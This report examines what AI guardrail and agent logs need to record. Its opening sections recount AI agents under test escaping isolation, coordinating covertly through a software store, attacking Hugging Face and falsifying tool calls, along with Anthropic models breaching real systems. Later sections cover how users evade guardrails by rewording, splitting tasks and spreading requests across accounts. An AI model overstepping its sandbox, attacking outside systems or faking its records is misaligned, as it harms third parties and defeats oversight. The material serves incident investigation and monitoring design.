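In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then gave three outside researchers access to its records for six days in total. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through an internal software store, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

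The researchers' main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Together these covered much of what is on the two lists.

The agents' reasoning explained why they attacked another company, which their actions alone could not. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the answers their test asked for. They kept going, and eventually carried out the attack, because they had wrongly concluded that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check. In Ezell and colleagues' terms, this was a cognitive error. An investigator with only a list of commands would probably have assumed that the agents were stealing answers.

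OpenAI's technical report on the incident contains evidence for the other two kinds of cause. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, which points to a contextual cause. The system factors include how OpenAI trained the main model involved. It was trained to be persistent, and during training it sometimes earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI did not intend.

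The transcripts lacked some basic fields. They had approximate start and end times but no time for each action, although the time of an event is one of the six items NIST requires in every audit record. OpenAI told the researchers that it couldn't reconstruct these in the time available. The researchers had to spend part of a six-day investigation estimating them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, for example in the output of a command. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. However, one estimate was off by about nine hours where known times were scarce.

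METR still does not know why a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at once at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. It suspects that some outside process ended them. A field giving the reason each run ended would probably have shown why, but neither list of recommended fields includes one.

The first transcripts the researchers received were also a poor sample. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. The larger set came from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To test it, the researchers took 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more. They estimate that the final set holds a little over 90% of the activity on the board.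 Some of the rest disappeared when the agents' working environments reset, and some transcripts appear to end early. About 7% of the transcripts also contain tool calls that the agents had falsified, all apparently small tests.

Even complete records would have been too long for three people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers used AI agents for most of the analysis, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another summarised a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. Separate fields for times, authors and reasons for stopping would have let the researchers answer some questions by counting, without relying on a model's reading of a transcript.

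A guardrail log would have been little help. OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity classifiers to measure what the models could do, so the classifiers made no decisions to log. According to The Decoder, METR believes an independent investigation should establish which safeguards were active at the time of an incident. For that, operators need to record their guardrail settings even when the guardrails are off.

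### How long detection took

The attack on Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. OpenAI had received earlier warnings.

| Date (2026) | What happened, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to test agents using the software store as a message board, and the on-call team advised that the test could continue. |
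| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone or something had gained administrator access to the software store. They took it offline and rebuilt it. |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool reported unusual activity linked to the same kind of test. |
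| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. |

Identifying the agents responsible therefore took nine days from the start of the attack and more than three weeks from the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response in July did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered, although the responders to the June alert had already identified it and their finding was on record.

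Investigators eventually made the connection through ordinary identifiers. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and access tokens among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Pustozerova and colleagues want logs to include the access tokens an agent used, which conflicts with OWASP's advice to keep readable tokens out of logs. Logging a fingerprint of each token instead would avoid the conflict. Two companies that computed fingerprints the same way could still match tokens without storing anything a thief could use.

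OpenAI now monitors its models' written reasoning more widely, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI built the system with this incident in mind, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly the system would detect a different kind of failure.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records and found that several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later searched far more widely, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. All the incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models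 connected.

An investigator who saw only the prompt would have believed that the models had no internet connection. The network log by itself would have made the connection look intentional. Investigators need both records to see the mistake, which supports the case Pustozerova and colleagues make for recording both the design and what happened.

Stored transcripts also let Anthropic find problems that had done no outside damage. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company ran automatic monitors over transcripts of recent internal tests. It found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own isolation software to reach outside resources it was not supposed to use, but it did find several configuration mistakes that models had made use of, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic could not have found these near misses if it had kept only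 the transcripts of tests that caused harm.

### Explaining a decision and replaying it

Explaining Thursday's failure takes little more than comparing 0.71 with 0.75. Replaying it means running the same message through the same system again, to see whether the result repeats or whether changing one thing affects it. A replay is a new event, so it can support an account of what happened but cannot replace the original record.

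To replay a classifier's decision, an engineer needs the same classifier version and settings, and the exact text the classifier received, which may differ from what the user typed if another guardrail masked or shortened it. Replaying an agent's run requires the model version, the system prompt, the scaffolding code, the contents of the agent's memory, and settings such as the temperature (how much randomness the model uses) and the random seed (the number that starts the random choices). The tools must also be in the same state. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a shopping cart, whose contents an investigator would need to know before, during and after the agent used it.

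Replaying only the guardrail is often easier. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ran stored transcripts through a reviewing model, offered to its customers, that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript tested. This is useful evidence that the reviewer can recognise such actions, but it doesn't show that the reviewer would have prevented the attack. An agent blocked early on might have tried something else, and the stored transcripts contain only what the agent did without being blocked.

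The configuration mistake suggested that the models in Anthropic's incidents attacked real systems because they had been led to believe everything was simulated. To test this, Anthropic edited one transcript to give the model stronger evidence that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, although it noted that real damage was now more likely. The false instruction was therefore not the whole explanation, at least in that case. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis.

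METR's researchers could not run this kind of test on the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. After the incident, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off access even for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it left outsiders with only the transcripts. Ezell and colleagues propose secure access for investigators, which would let a company withdraw a dangerous model without making replay impossible.

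Even when the model is available, a replay may not reproduce the failure because the model's output is partly random. If an agent takes a harmful action in 2% of its runs, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 replays will show it, and an investigator would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. A few clean replays therefore don't show that the original record is wrong. When hundreds of agents influence one another, as in the Hugging Face attack, a small difference in timing could change the outcome of a replay. Web pages may also have changed since the original run. A service that stored only a fingerprint of a message can't replay it.

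The operator in the worked case might also have replaced classifier 3.2 and deleted the user's message by the time the police called. The engineer would then be unable to replay the decision or check whether the message was harmful. But if the score, the threshold and the two versions were still on file, the engineer could tell that Wednesday's change had let the message through.

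## Which fields show that a guardrail has drifted?

The operator in the worked case raised a threshold on purpose, and a bad answer followed the next morning. A guardrail can also get worse slowly, or after a change that nobody expected to affect it. Engineers use the term "drift" for any change in a guardrail's performance over time. To detect drift, the operator has to compare thousands of records from different periods. The operator can explain a difference only if those records contain enough fields to rule out other causes.

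### Why a higher block rate proves little

Suppose a guardrail blocked 2% of requests in May and 3% in June. The increase has at least five possible explanations, including a rise in attacks.

| What changed | How it could raise the block rate | Fields that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Attacks increase, or a hospital joins and its staff write about injuries | Customer, application and language |
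| Main model | A new model writes more graphic answers, which the output check blocks | Main model version, system prompt version and stage of the check |
| Classifier | A supplier's update gives the same texts higher scores | Classifier version |
| Threshold | The operator lowers it from 0.80 to 0.75 | Threshold |
| Policy | The operator adds gambling to the forbidden topics | Policy version and the category behind each block |

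If only one of these fields changed at the start of June, that change is a likely cause of the increase in blocks. If the classifier and the threshold changed on the same day, the operator can apply the old threshold to June's raw scores and count the resulting blocks. Any increase that remains must come from something other than the threshold.

A change in the mix of traffic can raise the overall block rate even if the guardrail treats every group of users as before. If it blocks 2% of English requests and 8% of requests in another language, the overall rate rises from about 2% to 3% when the second language grows from almost nothing to a sixth of the traffic. On a small service, the rise may also be due to chance. Going from 20 blocks to 30 in 1,000 requests could easily be chance, but the same change in percentage over a million requests could not, so the operator also needs a count of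 everything the guardrail checked.

Version fields can mislead because a supplier may change a model without changing its name. According to *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its free classifier, the company plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and customers who rely on its scores may have to recalibrate their policies. The guide's sample response names the model only as "omni-moderation-latest", so the model name in a customer's records would be the same before and after an upgrade. The effect on scores can be large. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that when researchers rescored texts in 2023 that the Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, had scored in 2020, the average toxicity score was 34% lower.

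Main models change without notice too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 189 model services, which were queried hourly for more than four months. A model's behaviour can also change while its version stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which someone altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X.

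A new main model can even disable a guardrail that only checks users' messages. Some classifiers save computing time by reading the main model's embedding of a message, the list of numbers that represents the text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) imitated a model update by adding noise to these numbers. Before the change, the classifier scored a toxic comment higher than a harmless one in about 85% of pairs. Afterwards it did so in 50%, no better than chance. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, so an operator watching confidence would have seen little wrong. However, the noise was artificial and, by the paper's own formula, more than half as large as the embedding itself, so a real update might do much less damage. The result is still a good reason to record the main model's version with input checks as well as output checks.

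### A steady block rate can hide missed violations

The block rate can also stay flat while a guardrail gets worse. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on older online comments and tested it on 6,500 comments from 2017. The share of comments it labelled toxic fell by 0.11 percentage points, a change that would be hard to see on a chart. A general test for changes in wording raised no alarm. But attacks on people's identity had become more common, and the share of all comments that were toxic but missed by the classifier rose by 1.23 percentage points. Xin and colleagues could see this only because the comments already had toxicity labels.

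The raw scores offer some warning without labels, provided the operator stores them for allowed requests too. Banks have long used a measure called the population stability index to check whether their current customers still resemble the ones they used to build a credit model. To apply it to a guardrail, the operator divides the scores into ranges, or bins, and compares the share of requests in each bin with an earlier baseline:

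PSI = sum over all bins of (current share − baseline share) × ln(current share ÷ baseline share)

Here is the calculation for a hypothetical guardrail.

| Score | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | 90% | 84% | 0.004 |
| 0.40 to 0.69 | 7% | 10% | 0.011 |
| 0.70 and above | 3% | 6% | 0.021 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.036 |

By custom, a result below 0.1 means little has changed and a result above 0.25 means a major shift. This guardrail would not set off an alarm, although the top bin has doubled. If the guardrail blocks everything that scores 0.70 or more, its blocks have doubled as well. The rise from 2% to 3% produces an even smaller index, about 0.004 with only two bins, blocked and allowed. These thresholds are therefore a poor fit for guardrails, where the important requests are a small fraction of the total. An operator should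 track the top bin separately and base alarm levels on the normal variation in its own traffic.

The index also depends on the number of bins and the sample size, and it becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not the other. The operator should store the bin boundaries and baseline dates with each result. The index cannot explain why a shift happened. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a new lender that runs credit checks on everyone for marketing. A model that treats recent checks as a warning sign would then rate the whole population as riskier, although nobody's finances had changed.

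*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) tested drift alarms in a simulation. Each run gradually mixed one of ten kinds of harmful content into ordinary traffic screened by Llama Guard 3, an openly available guardrail model, with ten runs for each kind. The paper's own monitor, which uses the guardrail model's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, raised an alarm in all 100 runs, but also in 14 of 90 runs without an attack. A standard comparison of score distributions also detected all 100 attacks, with no false alarms.

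These results are encouraging, but the typical alarm came when the added content made up 11.5% of traffic, or 13.4% with the standard comparison. A real campaign that made up one request in a thousand might never trigger an alarm with either comparison. The choice of baseline also matters. When Sandoval and Topcu ran several campaigns in a row and added each one to the baseline, two of the later campaigns raised no alarm.

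### Sampling the requests that the guardrail allowed

Reviewers who see only blocked requests can overlook a collapse in performance. In this invented example, attackers discover new wording between January and June.

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Violations sent | 2,500 | 4,000 |
| Violations blocked | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| False alarms | 500 | 400 |
| Share of blocks that were right | 80% | 80% |
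| Share of violations caught | 80% | 40% |

The reviewers would find that 80% of blocks were right in both months and conclude that the guardrail was stable. To learn that it now misses most violations, the operator has to keep a random sample of allowed requests and have people label them.

Suppose a guardrail allows 1,000,000 requests in a month. The operator picks 10,000 of them at random, and reviewers find 8 violations. That is 0.08% of the sample, which suggests the guardrail missed about 800 violations that month. If it also correctly blocked 2,000 requests, users sent about 2,800 violations in total and the guardrail caught about 71% of them.

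This estimate is rough because it rests on only eight requests. The true number of missed violations could plausibly be anywhere from about 350 to 1,600, so the guardrail may have caught anywhere from 56% to 85% of violations. If the next month's estimate were 65%, the operator couldn't tell whether the guardrail had got worse. A sample of 100,000 requests with 80 violations would narrow the range to roughly 67% to 76%, but reviewers would have to read, and the operator would have to store, ten times as many private conversations.

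Operators can learn more from a small sample by choosing suspicious requests more often, as long as they record each request's chance of being chosen. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest does this every day to estimate how often its users see forbidden content. Items with higher risk scores are more likely to enter the sample, but every item has some chance. The method increased the share of violations in the samples by a factor of 6 to 11.

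A guardrail operator could keep one in 10 of the allowed requests that score just below the threshold and one in 200 of the rest. Each violation in the first group would then represent 10 requests, and each one in the second group would represent 200. Without a field for the chance of selection, nobody could use the sample to estimate violations across all traffic. The operator should sample low scores too, because Sandoval and Topcu found that classifiers often pass unsafe content with high confidence that it is safe.

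### Sending the same test requests on a schedule

An operator can send a fixed set of test requests every day to separate changes in the guardrail from changes in the traffic. If the score for an identical request changes, something in the system has changed. Each record should identify the test, the version of the test set and the expected verdict. The raw score can give early warning. If a harmful test's score falls from 0.95 to 0.82, it is still above a threshold of 0.80, but another drop of the same size would let the request through.

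The test set should include harmless requests so that the operator also notices new false alarms. Arize's *Designing Realtime Guardrails*, a guide from a company that sells monitoring software, labels each test request and compares the labels with the guardrail's decisions. One group consists of innocent questions with suspicious words, such as "Can you ignore the duplicate charge and just process one?"

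The records must label these requests as tests, as OWASP advises for security tests. Otherwise, if a service that normally blocks 2,000 of its 100,000 daily requests added 1,000 harmful tests and blocked them all, its block rate would rise from 2% to about 3% with no change in the guardrail. The guardrail should not be able to read the label, or it might treat tests differently from real requests. Outside auditors who test in secret would have to keep their own list of test requests.

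One weakness of fixed tests is that a classifier may have learned them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one guardrail model was right on 91% of 1,300 public test prompts but only 34% of 145 new ones. Some of the new prompts may have been harder, but an operator that relied on the public set would have been far too confident in the model.

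The second weakness is that fixed tests can't detect new kinds of attack. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used one month of data from 2023 to train a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. When they ran the unchanged detector on later data, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Test requests from the first month would have produced the same results throughout, so an operator needs new tests as well as old ones, and should report the two groups separately.

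Piet and colleagues also found that when they retrained a detector every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, its miss rate fell from 4% to 0.3%. This worked because most jailbreaks evolved slowly, and they warn that it fails against completely new attacks. A detector retrained weekly also needs a new version identifier each week.

### Differences between languages

An average across all users can hide the fact that a guardrail barely works for some of them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reports on three guardrail models tested in several languages. Each model ranked harmful text above harmless text in 73% to 87% of pairs in its best language, but in only 54% in its worst. The researchers also tested an ordinary toxicity classifier with one threshold for every language. It raised more false alarms in languages where its scores tended to be high and missed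 more violations where they tended to be low.

*MrGuard* (2025) likewise describes two guardrails that perform well in English and significantly worse in other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) warns that thresholds checked only in English give speakers of less widely supported languages markedly less reliable decisions, with no sign that anything is wrong. It recommends checking, for each language, how well scores match the real chance of a violation. Scores may not match it even in English, as six of the nine guardrail models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tended to be overconfident.

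A language field lets the operator calculate these figures for each language, but a simple random sample may contain too few requests in smaller languages. If 1% of traffic is in Swahili, a sample of 10,000 requests will include about 100 in Swahili, quite possibly with no violations among them. The operator would have to sample Swahili more heavily and record the different sampling rates.

The evidence on drift in working AI guardrails is thin, and none of these studies shows how quickly a guardrail on a live AI service loses accuracy. Sahoo et al. and Sandoval and Topcu simulated drift, while Xin et al. and Piet et al. used comments and prompts from years ago. The language studies compare languages and do not follow one guardrail over time. Pinterest has taken daily measurements for more than a year, but they cover social media posts, and the company keeps the actual rates confidential.

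### When the reviewers change

The estimate of 800 missed violations assumes that the reviewers made no mistakes. If they wrongly mark just one harmless request in 2,000 as a violation, about five of the eight violations in the sample will be false. Dobi and colleagues use a standard correction:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) ÷ (share of real violations recognised − false alarm rate)

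If the reviewers also recognise 90% of real violations, the corrected share is about 0.033%. The guardrail then missed about 330 violations rather than 800, and caught about 86% of violations. This correction requires the reviewers' error rates, which the operator can measure by giving them requests that specialists have already labelled.

Error rates this low are hard to achieve. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, a study of model refusals, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to judge whether answers were safe. Two people checked 300 of the judgments and agreed with 93.2% to 96.6% of them. That is good agreement for most purposes, but even 3% disagreement over 10,000 allowed requests would mean 300 disputed labels, far more than the eight violations the operator is trying to count. The real figure would probably be lower, because most everyday requests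 are easier to judge than the answers in that study. Operators should still have a second person check every apparent violation and keep both labels, because a rise in disagreement can show that the reviewers have changed rather than the guardrail.

The definition of a violation can also change. For example, reviewers might find 8 violations in May's sample and 14 in June's, after the operator began counting requests for prescription drugs without a prescription on June 1. If the reviewers relabel May's sample under the new definition and find 13, most of the increase came from the definition and the guardrail has probably not drifted. Pinterest relabels old samples for this reason, and stores the versions of the policy, the instructions and the AI model behind each label. An operator could not make this comparison if it had deleted the text of May's sample or had not recorded which definition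 its reviewers used.

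## Which fields reveal attempts to evade a guardrail?

Some missed violations come from people who keep rewording a request until the guardrail lets it through. As with best-of-N jailbreaking, which tries hundreds of variants of one prompt, the evidence is in the series of requests: what the same person asked earlier, how the wording changed after each denial, and what happened next. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists repeated probing and coordination between accounts as risks that may be visible only across several interactions. The company is testing a way to look for such patterns without letting its staff see the text. Any method of finding them depends on fields that connect one guardrail record to another.

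### Three hundred tries

Take a guardrail that stops 99% of a certain kind of harmful request. If each try has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

The operator might respond by suspending any account that reaches 50 denials. An attacker with one account would then have only about a 39% chance of success before the suspension. But if the attacker spreads the 300 tries over 30 accounts, each account gets about ten denials, well below the limit. Lowering the limit to eight would catch these accounts, but also many ordinary users, such as the nurses who kept asking about overdoses. If the records link the 30 accounts, the operator can keep the limit at 50 and apply it to the whole group, which would reach it when the accounts averaged fewer than two denials each.

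Real attempts are not independent. Slight variations of one prompt tend to fail together, which helps the operator, but an attacker who learns from each denial can do better than 1%. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a rival AI developer that tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's internal reasoning. The vast majority failed, and the developer then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. An operator that kept only the denials from such a trial would not know which techniques to expect next.

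### Fields that connect requests

| Field | What it can reveal | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Rewording within one conversation | Whether the user tried again in a new conversation |
| Account | Attempts across one account's conversations | Whether the account has one user, several or a thief |
| Organisation | Attempts from several accounts of one customer | Which of the customer's own users sent a request |
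| Payment, device and network details | Accounts that share a card, a device or an address | Whether one person controls them, since offices and families share these too |
| Time and order | Bursts of requests, and whether a rewording followed a denial | Why the user reworded the request |
| Similarity between texts | Different wordings of the same request | Whether two people who ask the same thing are working together |
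| Language and encoding | A switch to another language or a coded form of text after a denial | Whether the user switched to evade the guardrail or for convenience |
| What followed the denial | A rewording, a new topic or an allowed answer | What the user did on another service |

The account field can point to the wrong person. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen API keys, the credentials that a customer's software uses to reach a model. The hacker rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. An investigator who relied on the account field would have blamed those owners. Another account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, so its requests did not reflect one person's aims.

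A lack of further requests after a denial is also ambiguous. The developers of a platform for biology researchers built software that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. In Anthropic's records, a researcher who used this feature could look like someone who had given up.

### Why an exact fingerprint misses a reworded request

Microsoft's advice to log a fingerprint of each prompt works for exact repeats. The usual fingerprint, an exact hash, changes completely if a single character changes, so the hashes of "How do I unlock my phone?" and "How do I unlock my phone" don't show that the sentences are nearly identical.

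To find rewordings, the operator can compare embeddings, because texts with similar meanings usually have similar lists of numbers. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists drawn as arrows. A result near 1 means the arrows point in almost the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but in an example with only two, (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.96 with (0.6, 0.8) and 0 with (−0.6, 0.8).

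*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) treats high similarity among a user's denied requests as a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. It also recommends tracking sudden shifts in what a user wants, for example from general questions to running code. A similarity score of 0.91 means little without the earlier request used in the comparison, so the record should identify that request. It should also include the version of the embedding model, because embeddings from different models generally can't be compared.

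### Harmful tasks in harmless parts

Someone who rewords a blocked request to get it past a guardrail usually leaves denials in the log. But if they divide a harmful task into parts that each look harmless, the guardrail may allow every part, and a log of blocked requests will then have no record of the attempt.

One response is to store each user's most suspicious requests. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) kept up to 30 of these requests per user and had two models judge the whole list. The larger model ranked a harmful case above a harmless one in 71% of pairs when judging single prompts and 86% when judging the list. The smaller model improved only from 76% to 79%. False alarms still rose sharply when harmful users mixed in many harmless requests.

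*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) instead tracks what a user has obtained. Experts list the components that each kind of attack needs, such as the login page and email template for a phishing scam. After every session, a model marks which components the answers contained. The system combines the marks from all of a user's sessions and flags the user when the marked components cover enough of one attack. In a test with 336 scenarios, this caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% when the same model judged each session separately. About 95% of its flags were right, but the test set was balanced, and a much larger share of flags would be wrong on a service where attacks are rare.

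The method requires records of allowed answers, or at least of their components. It can recognise only attacks that the experts have already broken down into components. The test covered just two kinds of harm and assumed that the attacker kept one user ID. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device fingerprint, access token and network address, which are harder to vary between accounts.

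A record should identify the message that triggered the first flag, so that a reviewer can see how far the task had progressed. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on artificial conversations in which users split harmful tasks into parts for an agent. Most monitors caught 78% to 96% of these tasks when allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. However, even the best monitor's first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the task in only half of the cases. Most of the other first flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm.

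Some harm isn't visible in any conversation. Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The apps advertised their service as fully human, but the operator's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app.

### Linking accounts by what they ask

An attacker can also split a task across different accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) simulated this with hacking tasks. The paper's monitor gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from other accounts. Once a group has enough suspicious requests, a second model reads them together.

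| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |

The gain is modest, and on a service with a million harmless conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would interrupt 15,000 of them. Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with a full view of its scores and groups. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could split one attack across several groups, so the final version checks each request against more than one group. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompt under new user IDs.

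Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, studied distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Khilar added distillation campaigns, each spread over 50 accounts, to real chat messages and tried to detect them from the text alone. The detectors caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost none.

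These conditions favoured the defender, because the 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts in each test. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. On a large service the share would usually be far smaller.

Text works better alongside other links. If the operator already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card, Khilar's method found 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts. That is an upper limit, because the test used ideal alarm settings and assumed that the operator knew the campaign's size. It is still a good reason to store both kinds of link and record which kind connected two accounts.

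### Coordinated accounts in company reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three AI developers. Anthropic traced the exchanges to them through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, according to AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation*.

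Anthropic's September report gives figures for later campaigns, which it attributes to four Chinese companies. The averages in the last column assume that each company spread its requests evenly.

| Company | Accounts | Exchanges or requests | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
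| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A limit on each account's volume might have caught the first two campaigns, but six requests a day is ordinary use. Moonshot's requests would also have been hard to recognise from their text because, according to Anthropic, they came from Moonshot's customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model. Khilar warns that relayed requests from real people may be undetectable to any monitor that reads only text. Anthropic says it uses metadata to find accounts in the same proxy network, then tries to identify the organisation behind them instead of banning accounts one at a time.

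Bans often fail to keep these users out. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days of a ban in May 2026, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. To recognise a returning user, an AI provider has to keep some details from closed accounts that can link them to new ones. Anthropic could connect the reseller's account to earlier abuse because the account's logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

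These are Anthropic's own attributions, and the company doesn't report how many innocent accounts its methods link by mistake. Published cases also probably underrepresent attackers who leave few traces. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, which it selected from a larger number because it had enough detail to assess them thoroughly.

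### Signals and conclusions need separate fields

Many people have innocent reasons to reword a denied request. A safety researcher may be testing the guardrail, and a confused user may think the service misunderstood the question. Innocent activity can also look coordinated, as when students with the same homework send similar questions or a company runs one script from several accounts. When Khilar simulated customers running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts, the detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as it did for distillation.

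A monitor may also flag a conversation in which nothing harmful happened. Pramod and colleagues created versions of their harmful conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors designed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. Without a field for what the agent did next, records of these refusals would look the same as records of completed attacks.

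As of July 2025, Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI allows for such mistakes. The system scores patterns by the frequency and severity of harmful content and whether it recurs, and treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. A further automated or human review precedes any decision, and customers can usually explain themselves unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

Suppose a novelist asks how a character might poison a rival. The guardrail blocks her, so she explains the plot, rewords the question twice and finally gets an answer by asking in French. Her record should contain five similar requests in ten minutes, four denials, a change of language and an allowed answer. An attacker could leave the same signals. The label "evasion attempt" is a conclusion about her intent, so it belongs in a separate field, which should read "not assessed" until someone has examined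 the case. If the operator stores only the label, the novelist can't effectively challenge it, and a safety team may treat her next blocked request as a second offence.

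## What should be recorded when people review a flag?

When someone reviews a case like the novelist's, they have to decide whether to do nothing, warn her, close her account or, in rare cases, call the police. The guardrail's score and threshold don't explain that decision. Months later, other people may want to know who read the conversation, what they recommended and who made the final decision. Those questions are central to the lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

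### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, and employees reviewed it. O’Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, described the review in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's policies and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not notify the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

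The user opened a second account. On February 10, 2026, at age 18, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a staff member at the local secondary school, and then herself.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The company already had a system for recognising banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that it found the second account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave that account to the police too.

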